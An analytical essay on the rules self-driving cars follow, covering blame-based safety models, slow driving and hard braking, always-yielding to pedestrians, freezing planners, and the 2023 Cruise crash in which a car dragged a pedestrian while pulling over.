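Goodall objected to this way of thinking before RSS existed. He responded to the suggestion that self-driving cars will rarely be responsible for crashes by arguing that being free of liability is not the same as behaving ethically, and that a car should also protect people who are at fault. Blame is a proxy for harm. Most ways of avoiding blame also avoid crashes, but when someone else makes the mistake, a car can avoid blame without avoiding the crash.

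Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They say that requiring cars to avoid every accident could force them to travel extremely slowly, and they added the duty to evade so that a car would not carry on when another driver was in the wrong. RSS also only sets limits. A separate planner chooses the car's path within them and can slow the car near a distracted pedestrian if its cost function favours doing so. The model therefore permits these avoidable crashes, but it requires only those in which nothing short of hard braking or a second collision would save someone.

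How reassuring this is depends on the company. By Casey's reasoning, a manufacturer that can prove its car was blameless has little financial reason to make the car more cautious if that lengthens trips. But RSS does not determine legal responsibility, and a court might well ask why the car didn't slow down.

Other researchers have accepted the basic idea but found gaps in it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that one car cannot ensure absolute safety by itself, and describes a guarantee, covering only the next one or two seconds, that the car will not cause a collision. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), delays could lead two cars to calculate different moments when blame begins, and it isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues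 concede that when something blocks the view, a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. It criticises the original proposal for expressing the cars' motion in equations without putting the rules into formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) draws a sixth rule from the proposal's text, that a car changing lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap. Without this rule, a car could obey the other five and still never merge.

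A crash in Santa Monica, California, in early 2026 shows how hard it is to separate blame from care. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) reports that a nine-year-old darted into the road mid-block, in front of an elementary school during morning drop-off. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked hard but couldn't stop in time. The child was not seriously hurt. Many people would blame neither the car nor its speed, while others would expect any driver outside a school at that hour to be ready for a child to run out. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour and about 3.5 metres from 10.

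### Cars that broke the rules in 2025 and 2026

Operators have a practical reason to loosen strict rules. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. But in 48 of the crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. More assertive driving would not have prevented those 24 unless the Waymos had run stop signs or red lights.

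Some rules should stay strict, and Waymo's cars have broken one of them. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* mentions cars in Texas that failed to stop for the stop signs on school buses as children got off. Waymo then recalled the software. Even when the road beside a stopped school bus is empty, passing may be unsafe because a child could walk out from in front of the bus. A planner that weighed this law against a minute's delay would need a very high penalty for breaking it, and a hard constraint would be simpler.

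Tesla's driver-assistance software has faced similar complaints. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* refers to recent testing in which the software broke speed limits and passed cyclists illegally. Passing a cyclist is one of the cases in which Goodall wants some flexibility, since nobody wants to follow a bicycle for miles because the car won't cross a double yellow line. An illegal pass could be sensible on a clear road or dangerous on a narrow one, so counting violations does little to show whether the software's judgement was bad.

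The incident with the largest consequences happened on November 6, 2026, on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that a driverless Waymo reached the front of the queue, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers swerved into the gap to block it, and it eventually fell back into line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds that the car had briefly used the shoulder.

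This resembles what Gerdes and Thornton recommend when an obstacle blocks the lane. Their simulated car goes around it on whichever side is safe, including the shoulder. If the Waymo treated the patrol cars as an ordinary obstruction, its lane rules were flexible enough but lacked an exception for a road that police have blocked on purpose. It may also have failed to recognise what the officers were doing. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break too, but common sense told him to stay behind a police car swerving with its lights on.

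Waymo managers told reporters in 2025 that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". It is unclear whether that change contributed to the incident at the traffic break, so the incident is weak evidence against loosening rules in general. It still shows the kind of exception that a looser rule needs.

California banned Waymo from its freeways that month, and the state's motor vehicle department called the company's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to AutoSpies. Waymo then stopped using interstates nationwide, Hogan reports. The recall filing that followed lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo's cars may not make any highway trips until the company is confident that they can handle closed lanes.

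Waymo's other recall that day arose from a crash on May 8, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A driver would have understood that the order to stop still applied when the officer was out of sight. Waymo sent out a software update to fix this between mid-September and early November.

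## Driving slowly, braking hard and refusing to move

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model does not require a car to avoid every accident, because that requirement might force the car to crawl. Without this limit, the rule would be to keep the risk of causing a crash as low as possible. A car that followed that rule literally would hardly move, even though most people would accept the rule as a description of careful driving. Some of the risk the car avoided would pass to the people around it.

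### The safest speed is zero

A faster car travels further before its software reacts, needs more room to stop and hits harder. Suppose, as a simplification, that the risk of causing a crash, weighted by severity, grows with the square of the speed $v$, so that each mile adds $av^2$ to the planner's score. As with the car that never leaves the driveway, the score is lowest at a standstill unless engineers also count time. A mile takes $1/v$ hours, so the total for a mile and the speed that minimises it are

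$$J(v) = av^2 + \frac{b}{v}, \qquad v^* = \left(\frac{b}{2a}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $a$ is the weight on risk and $b$ the weight on time. If engineers tune the weights so that the car drives at 45 mph, and then make risk eight times as important, the best speed halves to 22.5 mph. At a thousand times, it falls to 4.5 mph. "As low as possible" gives time no weight at all, so the car stays where it is. Software that learns to drive from penalties for crashing can reach the same answer by trial and error and learn to stay parked.

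The score also leaves out crashes that the car doesn't cause. When one vehicle runs into the back of another, the law usually blames the driver behind, so a car can improve its score by driving at a speed that makes other people more likely to hit it.

### Driving at 25 mph when traffic does 45

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 25 mph on a road where everyone else does 45. The driver behind closes at 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, and has to slow to 25 mph before the gap runs out. The distance needed is

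$$d = \Delta v\,t + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $t$ is the driver's reaction time and $b$ now stands for how hard the driver brakes. An alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, uses up 13.4 metres of the gap while reacting and 13.3 while braking. The table adds a driver who is looking at a phone and takes 5 seconds to react.

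| Speed of the car ahead | Closing speed | Gap an alert driver needs | Gap a distracted driver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 5 mph | 4 m | 12 m |
| 25 mph | 20 mph | 27 m | 58 m |
| Stationary | 45 mph | 98 m | 168 m |

A driver approaching from behind will easily have 27 metres on a straight road in daylight, but is less likely to have that distance just past a bend, or when the vehicle in between changes lanes at the last moment and reveals the slow car.

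If the driver behind never brakes and the two cars weigh the same, each car's speed changes by about 10 mph. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) gives injury rates for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. When the speed change was 10 mph or less, 4.5% of occupants had at least a moderate injury. For speed changes of 21 to 30 mph, the range for a stationary car hit at 45 mph, 29.2% did. The rates cover crashes from every direction and cars that are now very old, so they are only a rough guide.

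A slow car also faces this danger more often, because more drivers catch up with it. If $q$ vehicles an hour travel at speed $u$ and the slow car travels at $v$, the number that catch up with it per mile is $q(1/v - 1/u)$. With 600 vehicles an hour doing 45 mph, a car at 40 mph has fewer than two vehicles catch up with it per mile, and a car at 25 mph has almost eleven. The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer generalized this argument in 1971. In his analysis, the number of times a driver passes or gets passed is lowest at the median speed and rises on either side.

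### What studies of slow drivers found

The best-known evidence that slow driving is dangerous comes from David Solomon's 1964 study of 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural US highway. Solomon plotted the crash rate against deviation from the average speed and got a U-shaped curve. *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*, by Davis, Davuluri and Pei, reports that the daytime crash rate was lowest about 10 mph above the average speed and roughly 300 times higher at 30 mph below it. A 1968 study of interstate freeways found a similar curve.

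Later researchers found several reasons to doubt the 300-fold difference. Solomon counted vehicles that were slowing to turn when they crashed, but measured ordinary traffic away from junctions, where few vehicles were turning. A driver hit while slowing to turn left was going slowly because of the turn, which has little to do with choosing to drive at a low speed.

The speeds were also unreliable, because many were estimates by police officers, witnesses or the drivers. In 1970 White and Wilson showed that plausible errors in these estimates could produce a curve like Solomon's even if speed made no difference to the risk. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 vehicles travel very slowly and all vehicles are equally likely to crash. Of 1,000 vehicles in crashes, 10 should be slow. If the police wrongly record 5% of the other 990 as very slow, about 60 will be recorded as slow, and slow vehicles will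 appear to crash six times as often as they do.

The Research Triangle Institute tried to fix both problems by sending trained investigators to crash sites in Indiana and using speed sensors in the road. Turning vehicles accounted for 44% of the crashes. Without them, the risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed, but vehicles travelling much faster or slower still crashed at about six times the average rate. Researchers in Adelaide, Australia, later compared the reconstructed speeds of crashed cars with the speeds of other cars at the same places under similar conditions, and found no added risk at low speeds.

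Davis and colleagues reanalysed 10 of the Adelaide crashes, along with 10 from Minnesota, and found no U-shaped curve either. But they studied vehicles that had run off the road, which is a poor test of whether a slow car gets hit from behind. The main Adelaide study covered speeds down to 35 km/h on roads with a 60 km/h limit, a difference of about 16 mph. Another Australian team could not find any drivers going as slowly as Solomon's slowest. People so rarely drive at 25 mph in 45 mph traffic that research on human drivers is of little use for judging a self-driving car that does.

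People who drive slowly may also be unusual. In one US study of drivers stopped by police at night, 48% of those going more than 10 mph below the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those speeding by 10 mph or more. Drunk drivers may explain part of the danger that the early studies attributed to low speed. Alcohol does not impair a computer, so a self-driving car would not have the same crash rate at the same speed.

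Driving 5 or 10 mph slower than the traffic is probably harmless in most places. The concern about driving 20 mph slower is based more on the arithmetic than on the crash studies.

### Google's slow cars and fast cars

In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, noticed traffic backing up behind a Google prototype driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The passenger took the controls and pulled over. The officer talked to the operators about impeding traffic but didn't give them a ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015). Google had capped the prototype at 25 mph for safety and to make the cars "feel friendly and approachable". Inverse's *Google's Driverless Car Is Pulled Over for Driving Too Slowly* quotes the police as saying the car was allowed on that road because its class of vehicle could use roads with limits up to 35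 mph.

The speed cap had no exception for faster roads. An alert driver doing 35 mph would have needed about 11 metres to slow down behind the car, so the danger was fairly small and the main problem was the queue. Google would have done better to keep the prototype off such roads than to let it go faster, because the cap also protected anyone the car might hit.

A year earlier, Google had taken the opposite approach with the ordinary cars it had modified for testing. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, said they could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the vehicles around them were speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. The UK transport department responded that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars, according to BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*.

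Dolgov's argument is weaker than it sounds. If traffic does 55 mph where the limit is 45, a car that obeys the limit is 10 mph slower than average, and the Indiana study found that a gap that size made little difference to risk. Speeding up to 55 gives the car 49% more kinetic energy. According to a 1993 analysis that the Federal Highway Administration cites, a driver's chance of death rises with the fourth power of the speed change in the crash. If that change grew in proportion to travel speed, going from 45 to 55 mph would more than double the driver's chance of death in a crash. Matching traffic makes more sense on a busy motorway, where a slower car forces many drivers to change lanes, than on a quiet road with one speeding driver behind.

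### Waiting for a turn that never comes

Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop. In a 2009 test, one could not get through at all, The New York Times reports in *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*. A profile of the team, quoted in Wei's *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (2013), describes a related fault. Human drivers start to move while the previous car is still crossing, but Google's car waited until the intersection was completely clear and lost its turn.

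Better sensors would not have helped, because the other drivers really hadn't stopped. The rule worked only if they obeyed the law. Even if everyone obeyed it, two cars with the same software could get stuck if they arrived at the same moment and each waited for the other to go first, unless the programmers had added a way to break the tie.

Google changed the program so that the car inches forward to claim its turn while checking whether the other drivers are letting it go. The design researcher Donald Norman told The New York Times that such cars "have to learn to be aggressive in the right amount", and that the amount depends on the culture. This is sensible but hard to turn into a number, because inching forward in a way that is too aggressive in one city may seem too cautious in another.

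Cars were still getting stuck at this kind of junction many years later. The Miami Herald describes three Waymos in Atlanta that stopped side by side at a broken traffic light, blocking every lane in their direction. The light was flashing red, which drivers should treat as a stop sign. The newspaper links the scene to an earlier suspension of service in San Francisco and suggests that the cars lacked the four-way-stop rule. Waymo said that its cars did treat dark signals as four-way stops during the San Francisco failure, which happened in a power cut in December 2025. The company said some cars also sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and the requests piled up. If so, the rule they followed too literally was the one about asking for confirmation, which works for one broken light but not for hundreds.

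A self-driving car's cost function usually leaves out the people waiting behind it when it hesitates. In September 2022, an empty Cruise robotaxi took seven minutes to clear the tracks in front of a San Francisco tram full of baseball fans, according to an account reproduced on Slashdot. If the tram had 100 people on board, they would have lost almost 12 hours in total, worth about $310 at the federal rate. The following January, another Cruise car sat across an intersection and delayed a bus by six minutes while other cars drove around it. City officials complained that driverless cars had "interfered with traffic and transit operations", and Fortune (2023) reports that the officials asked for better performance before the paid services expanded.

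### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also get stuck when everyone around it behaves normally. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", which affects robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements, even though a usable path typically exists.

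The first cause is uncertainty that grows over time. If a robot's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed could be wrong by half a metre per second in either direction, then four seconds later the pedestrian could be anywhere in a strip 4 metres wide. Five pedestrians standing 4 metres apart would close off 20 metres. If the planner represents their positions as bell curves, which never reach zero, a rule against every possible collision excludes all paths, including standing still, since someone might walk into the robot, so engineers have to choose a probability small enough to ignore.

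Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that predicting each person's movements more accurately is not enough to prevent freezing, because a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of where everyone would walk. If a row of people walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, the planner finds no gap between their predicted paths. In reality they would move aside a little, as people do for each other, but the planner has predicted their paths as if the robot weren't there.

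Trautman's solution is to predict the robot and the people together. The software starts with a separate prediction for each of them, in the form of a probability for every possible path. It multiplies these to get the probability of a combination of paths, then reduces that probability if the paths bring anyone too close together. For each pair at each moment, the reduction is a factor of

$$1 - \alpha\,e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

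where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ controls the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor is zero when two paths meet and close to one when they are far apart. The most probable combination is usually one in which the robot and the people each give way slightly, and the robot takes its part of that combination as its plan.

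In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot about the size of a human torso had to cross 6 metres among the customers. In 488 completed runs, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering by remote control, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Trautman describes one run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

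In these tests, the planner that expected no help from anyone was also the more dangerous one. The evidence is limited because an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, and because the researchers completed only 488 of about 800 attempted runs. A slow robot in a cafeteria also does little harm when it wrongly expects someone to step aside, but a car that made the same mistake could kill that person. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, notes that predicting people and robots separately can also make a planner too aggressive instead of too cautious.

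Another approach is to keep the robot away from places where it might freeze. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) use predicted pedestrian paths to map these places and steer the robot around them, and they report more than 80% less freezing in difficult scenes. A car in a traffic lane usually can't detour around a crowd, but it can apply the same idea by waiting to enter a junction until it has room to leave.

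A self-driving car can also get stuck when merging onto a busy motorway. If its planner assumes that other drivers won't adjust their speed, the car may find no gap long enough and wait at the end of the slip road. Human drivers signal and start to move over, and somebody usually lets them in.

### Hard braking and the driver behind

A rule to brake whenever a collision is possible is easy to write, but whether braking is safe depends on who is behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, one second (13.4 metres) apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

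| How hard the front car brakes | Gap the driver behind needs | Result at a one-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 6 m | No collision |
| 5 m/s² | 15 m | Collision at about 10 mph |
| 8 m/s² | 22 m | Collision at about 24 mph |

The driver behind is following too closely and would probably be blamed for a collision. But the self-driving car has measured the gap behind it, or could, and can often avoid the collision by braking earlier and more gently. A rule based only on what is ahead of the car doesn't account for this.

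Google's early record contains several similar rear-end collisions. Fortune (2015) reports, citing project director Chris Urmson, that in July 2015 a driver ran into one of Google's cars after it and two other cars had stopped at a green light to avoid blocking the intersection. Google's car behaved correctly, and an attentive driver could have seen that all three cars had stopped. In August, another of its cars slowed for a pedestrian, and the employee on board also pressed the brake. A sedan hit the car from behind, and the employee went to hospital with mild whiplash. Google said that the software alone might have braked less hard and stopped closer to the crosswalk, leaving the sedan more room, but it couldn't say whether that would have prevented the collision.

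The software sometimes overreacted. During a demonstration for New York Times journalists, a Google car jerked to the right because an oncoming vehicle was approaching a red light too fast. The other driver stopped in time. A car that reacted to every driver who brakes late would brake or swerve many times a day.

US regulators have since investigated two companies over hard braking. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, then owned by General Motors, in December 2022. The agency said that in the three crashes that prompted it, Cruise cars braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind, who then hit them. If the software was reacting to the vehicle behind, this is an unusually clear case of a rule defeating its purpose, because braking shortens the gap to whoever is following. NHTSA did not publish the calculations that led to the braking, so the cause could have been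 something else. Cruise recalled almost 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 to update their software, and the agency closed the case.

Amazon's Zoox came under investigation in May 2024 after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Both riders had minor injuries. The following year, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking. A motorcyclist has no crumple zone or seat belt, so a planner that treats every vehicle behind as a car will underestimate the harm a sudden stop can do.

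### Braking for things that aren't there

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. Drivers sometimes report that it brakes when nothing is in the way, for instance under a bridge. NHTSA began an investigation of Tesla over such complaints in 2022, after more than 350 owners reported unexpected braking. The agency's 2024 rule on emergency braking includes two tests for false alarms. The car must drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, without braking hard in either.

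Mistaking a bridge for an obstacle is a perception error, but the braking rule also matters because engineers decide how sure the software must be before the car brakes. If the rule is to brake for anything that could possibly be an obstacle, the car will brake for every false alarm to avoid missing even one real obstacle.

Real emergencies are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose a system meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles and raises a false alarm once every 10,000. In a million miles it brakes hard 110 times, and 100 of those stops are unnecessary. It can still reduce the total number of crashes. If each false stop has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end collision, the 100 false stops cause one collision on average, so the system has to prevent more than one crash in the ten real emergencies. The result would change on a motorway with traffic close behind,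 where a false stop might be far more likely to end in a collision.

Braking in stages can reduce false alarms without missing real obstacles. The car can slow slightly while it rechecks its sensor data, then brake fully if the obstacle is still there. At 30 mph, the car travels about 2.7 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable when the obstacle is 40 metres away but may not be when it is 12 metres away.

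Leaving a safe gap can cause milder trouble. Bill Windsor, an insurance safety expert, told The New York Times that his Volvo's cruise control kept a gap large enough for other cars to squeeze into, and that drivers often tried. The car must then slow down to restore the gap, but this delays the trip less than drivers sometimes imagine. If the car keeps a two-second gap, each car that cuts in adds about two seconds, so even one a minute lengthens the trip by only about 3%.

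### How often other drivers hit self-driving cars from behind

Google's cars had been in 16 crashes by September 2015, most of them minor, and 12 were rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, according to Fortune (2015). Urmson had said that summer that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be". In 62% of the more serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, the Waymo was hit from behind.

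Neither figure shows that the cars brake too much. Half of the Waymos hit from behind were already waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Some of the others may have braked hard, but a vehicle can be hit while slowing normally for a turn.

One would also expect a car that rarely causes crashes to have a high share of rear-end collisions. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance. They cause 60 and other people cause 40, including 25 in which someone hits them from behind. A self-driving car that causes only 5 crashes over the same distance, and gets hit exactly as often, has 45 crashes. Rear-end collisions make up 56% of its crashes, compared with 25% for the human drivers, although the number of them is the same. To find out whether the car's braking is a problem, a researcher would have to compare its rear-end collisions per mile with those of human drivers on the same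 streets.

Other drivers may also change how they behave. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) describes work by Chatterjee and Davis, who predict that people will react more slowly and follow more closely as self-driving cars become more common, which would cancel some of the safety benefit. This is a prediction about incentives, though, and drivers might keep further back from a car known for sudden stops.

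### Cars that always yield to people

The third cautious rule is never to move towards a person. Anyone who knows about this rule can stop the car by standing in front of it, although the rule seems even harder to object to than the other two.

The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this in 2016 as a game of chicken between a pedestrian who wants to cross and a car that wants to keep going. The version below uses invented scores, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second.

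| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the pedestrian is sure to cross, the car does better by yielding. If the car is sure to keep going, the pedestrian does better by waiting. With a human driver, the pedestrian can't be sure. If $q$ is the chance that the driver doesn't stop, crossing is worthwhile only when

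$$(1-q) \times 1 > q \times 1{,}000$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 0.1%. Drivers are distracted or drunk often enough for most people to wait. A car that always yields brings $q$ down to zero, so the pedestrian crosses every time and the car never gets its turn. As Di and colleagues summarise Millard-Ball's finding, people may cross recklessly even when the car has the right of way, because they expect it to take evasive action.

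The model overstates the pedestrian's advantage. At 25 mph, with a response time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a self-driving car needs about 13 metres to stop, so stepping out 5 metres ahead of it is still dangerous. Pedestrians also can't know that the sensors have detected them, and with these scores a failure rate of one in a thousand would be enough to make them wait. Their advantage is greatest when the car is already slow or stationary.

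In a crowd, nobody has to exploit the car deliberately. Suppose people cross at random in front of a stopped car, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the car will move only when it expects a clear gap of $G$ seconds. Its average wait is

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda G} - \lambda G - 1}{\lambda}$$

With a gap of 5 seconds, the wait grows very quickly as the street gets busier.

| People crossing | Average wait |
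|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| One every second | 2 minutes 22 seconds |
| Two every second | About 3 hours |

A human driver outside a stadium creeps forward instead of waiting three hours, and people let the car through. Trautman's planner is designed to predict this cooperation.

Millard-Ball also thought that cars that always yield could make city streets much better for walking, although the cars would be slower there and fewer people might want to use them. Whether stepping out in front of the cars abuses the rule depends partly on the street. On a shopping street where pedestrians have long had to wait for traffic, many residents would welcome the change.

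Refusing to move is much harder to defend when the person in front of the car wants to trap someone inside. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman in it for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. A human driver could have reversed, or edged forward and sounded the horn. People quickly learn what makes these cars stop. In 2023, protesters in the same city had already found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

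Letting the car creep forward after someone has blocked it for a minute could kill a person who has collapsed against the bumper or whose wheelchair has broken down, if the car mistakes them for a harasser. Reversing is safer if the road behind is clear, though two people can block both directions. It may be better to let remote staff who can see the camera images and talk to the passenger decide whether the car should move, provided they answer quickly. The car can also lock its doors, record what happens and call the police. These steps don't free the passenger immediately, but they make trapping the car riskier for the people who do it.

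### Whether caution still saves lives

Slower driving reduces injuries, and the evidence for this is considerably better than the evidence that slow cars are dangerous. A 1995 European review cited by the Federal Highway Administration found that 5% of pedestrians died when a vehicle hit them at 20 mph, 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph. These percentages are probably too high, because people with slight injuries are often missing from the records of pedestrian collisions, but few researchers doubt that the risk rises steeply. *Using Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024) cites guidance that pedestrians can generally escape serious injury only at impact speeds up to 20 to 30 km/h.

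A slow car can do less harm overall even if it causes more rear-end collisions. On those figures, hitting a pedestrian at 30 mph instead of 40 saves 0.4 lives on average. If a car doing 40 mph runs into the back of one doing 30, each vehicle's speed changes by about 5 mph, and about 4.5% of occupants would have a moderate or worse injury. The number of these injuries would equal the number of lives saved only if about nine people were in such collisions for every pedestrian hit, and most of the injuries would be far less serious than a death.

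That comparison favours caution where there are pedestrians. On a motorway there are almost none, so the same 10 mph reduction mainly affects other vehicles. Crashes between vehicles going the same way made up less than a third of all US crashes in 1996 and only 5% of fatal ones, so they were common but seldom deadly. A fleet of very slow cars could change both figures.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a study comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The result is encouraging, since Waymo's cars were known for hesitating and braking readily during much of that period. But the company analysed its own cars, which mostly stayed on city streets rather than freeways, and the human figures depend on estimates of how many injuries are missing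 from police reports.

The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from caution. Waymo's cars are never drunk or tired, and they look in every direction at once. A less hesitant car with the same sensors might be just as safe, or safer. To find out, a company would have to run a more cautious and a less cautious version of its software on the same streets and count every crash, including those in which someone else hit its car.

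## Stopping or pulling over when something has gone wrong

A self-driving car needs a rule for when it cannot continue its trip, for example because a sensor has failed, it has just hit something, or its software can't interpret the situation. The usual rule is to reach a safe stop. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and a car that pulls over to get out of the way can drag someone along the road.

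### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Engineers call this stop the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of much of the industry's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. California's regulations describe it as a low-risk operating condition that the car enters when its automated driving system fails.

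Neither definition specifies how low the risk must be or where the car may stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be objectively minimal, despite the name. The legal scholar Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum safety requirement to SAE's definition, so that some stops would be too dangerous to qualify.

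In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which also lists a late amendment replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Smith regrets that SAE may adopt the new term too. The new term is arguably more accurate, since a stop reduces some risks without making the total as low as possible, but it still doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

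In a filing, the robotaxi operator Cruise (2024) described its rules for stopping or pulling over when something went wrong. The car's response depended on how much of its driving system still worked.

| What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Driving is impaired | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| Part of the main driving system is lost | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
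| The whole main driving system is lost | Stops quickly in its lane |

Whether any of these stops makes people safer depends on where the car is and what is around or under it. Stopping in the lane is fairly safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway. Pulling over takes the car through space a cyclist may be using, and the Waymo that hit a utility pole in Phoenix was pulling over. Braking hard can also cause a rear-end collision, which was the concern in Cruise's later recall over unexpected braking.

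### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise's filing contains two reports that it commissioned after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, yet the firm's report does not cover discussions inside General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. But many of the timings come from the car's own recordings, and Koopman, a severe critic of Cruise, relies on them himself.

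Shortly before 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and its driver fled.

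She landed 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at 18 mph. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute but was now losing her, and soon it detected only that something was in the road ahead. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact.

| Seconds after the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
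| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

While pulling over, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also wrote that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan struck her about two seconds before the latest point at which braking would have avoided her. Koopman adds that the Cruise car accelerated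 from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to take care around people in crosswalks, including by slowing down.

### Why the car pulled over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's software was designed to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. The car would either stay still or pull out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe the impact seemed.

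The right response to this collision was an emergency stop. But the front of the car hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software incorrectly located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered a milder response, an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

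The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body interfered with the wheels enough to trigger a fault response. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout.

### Whether a better rule would have prevented the dragging

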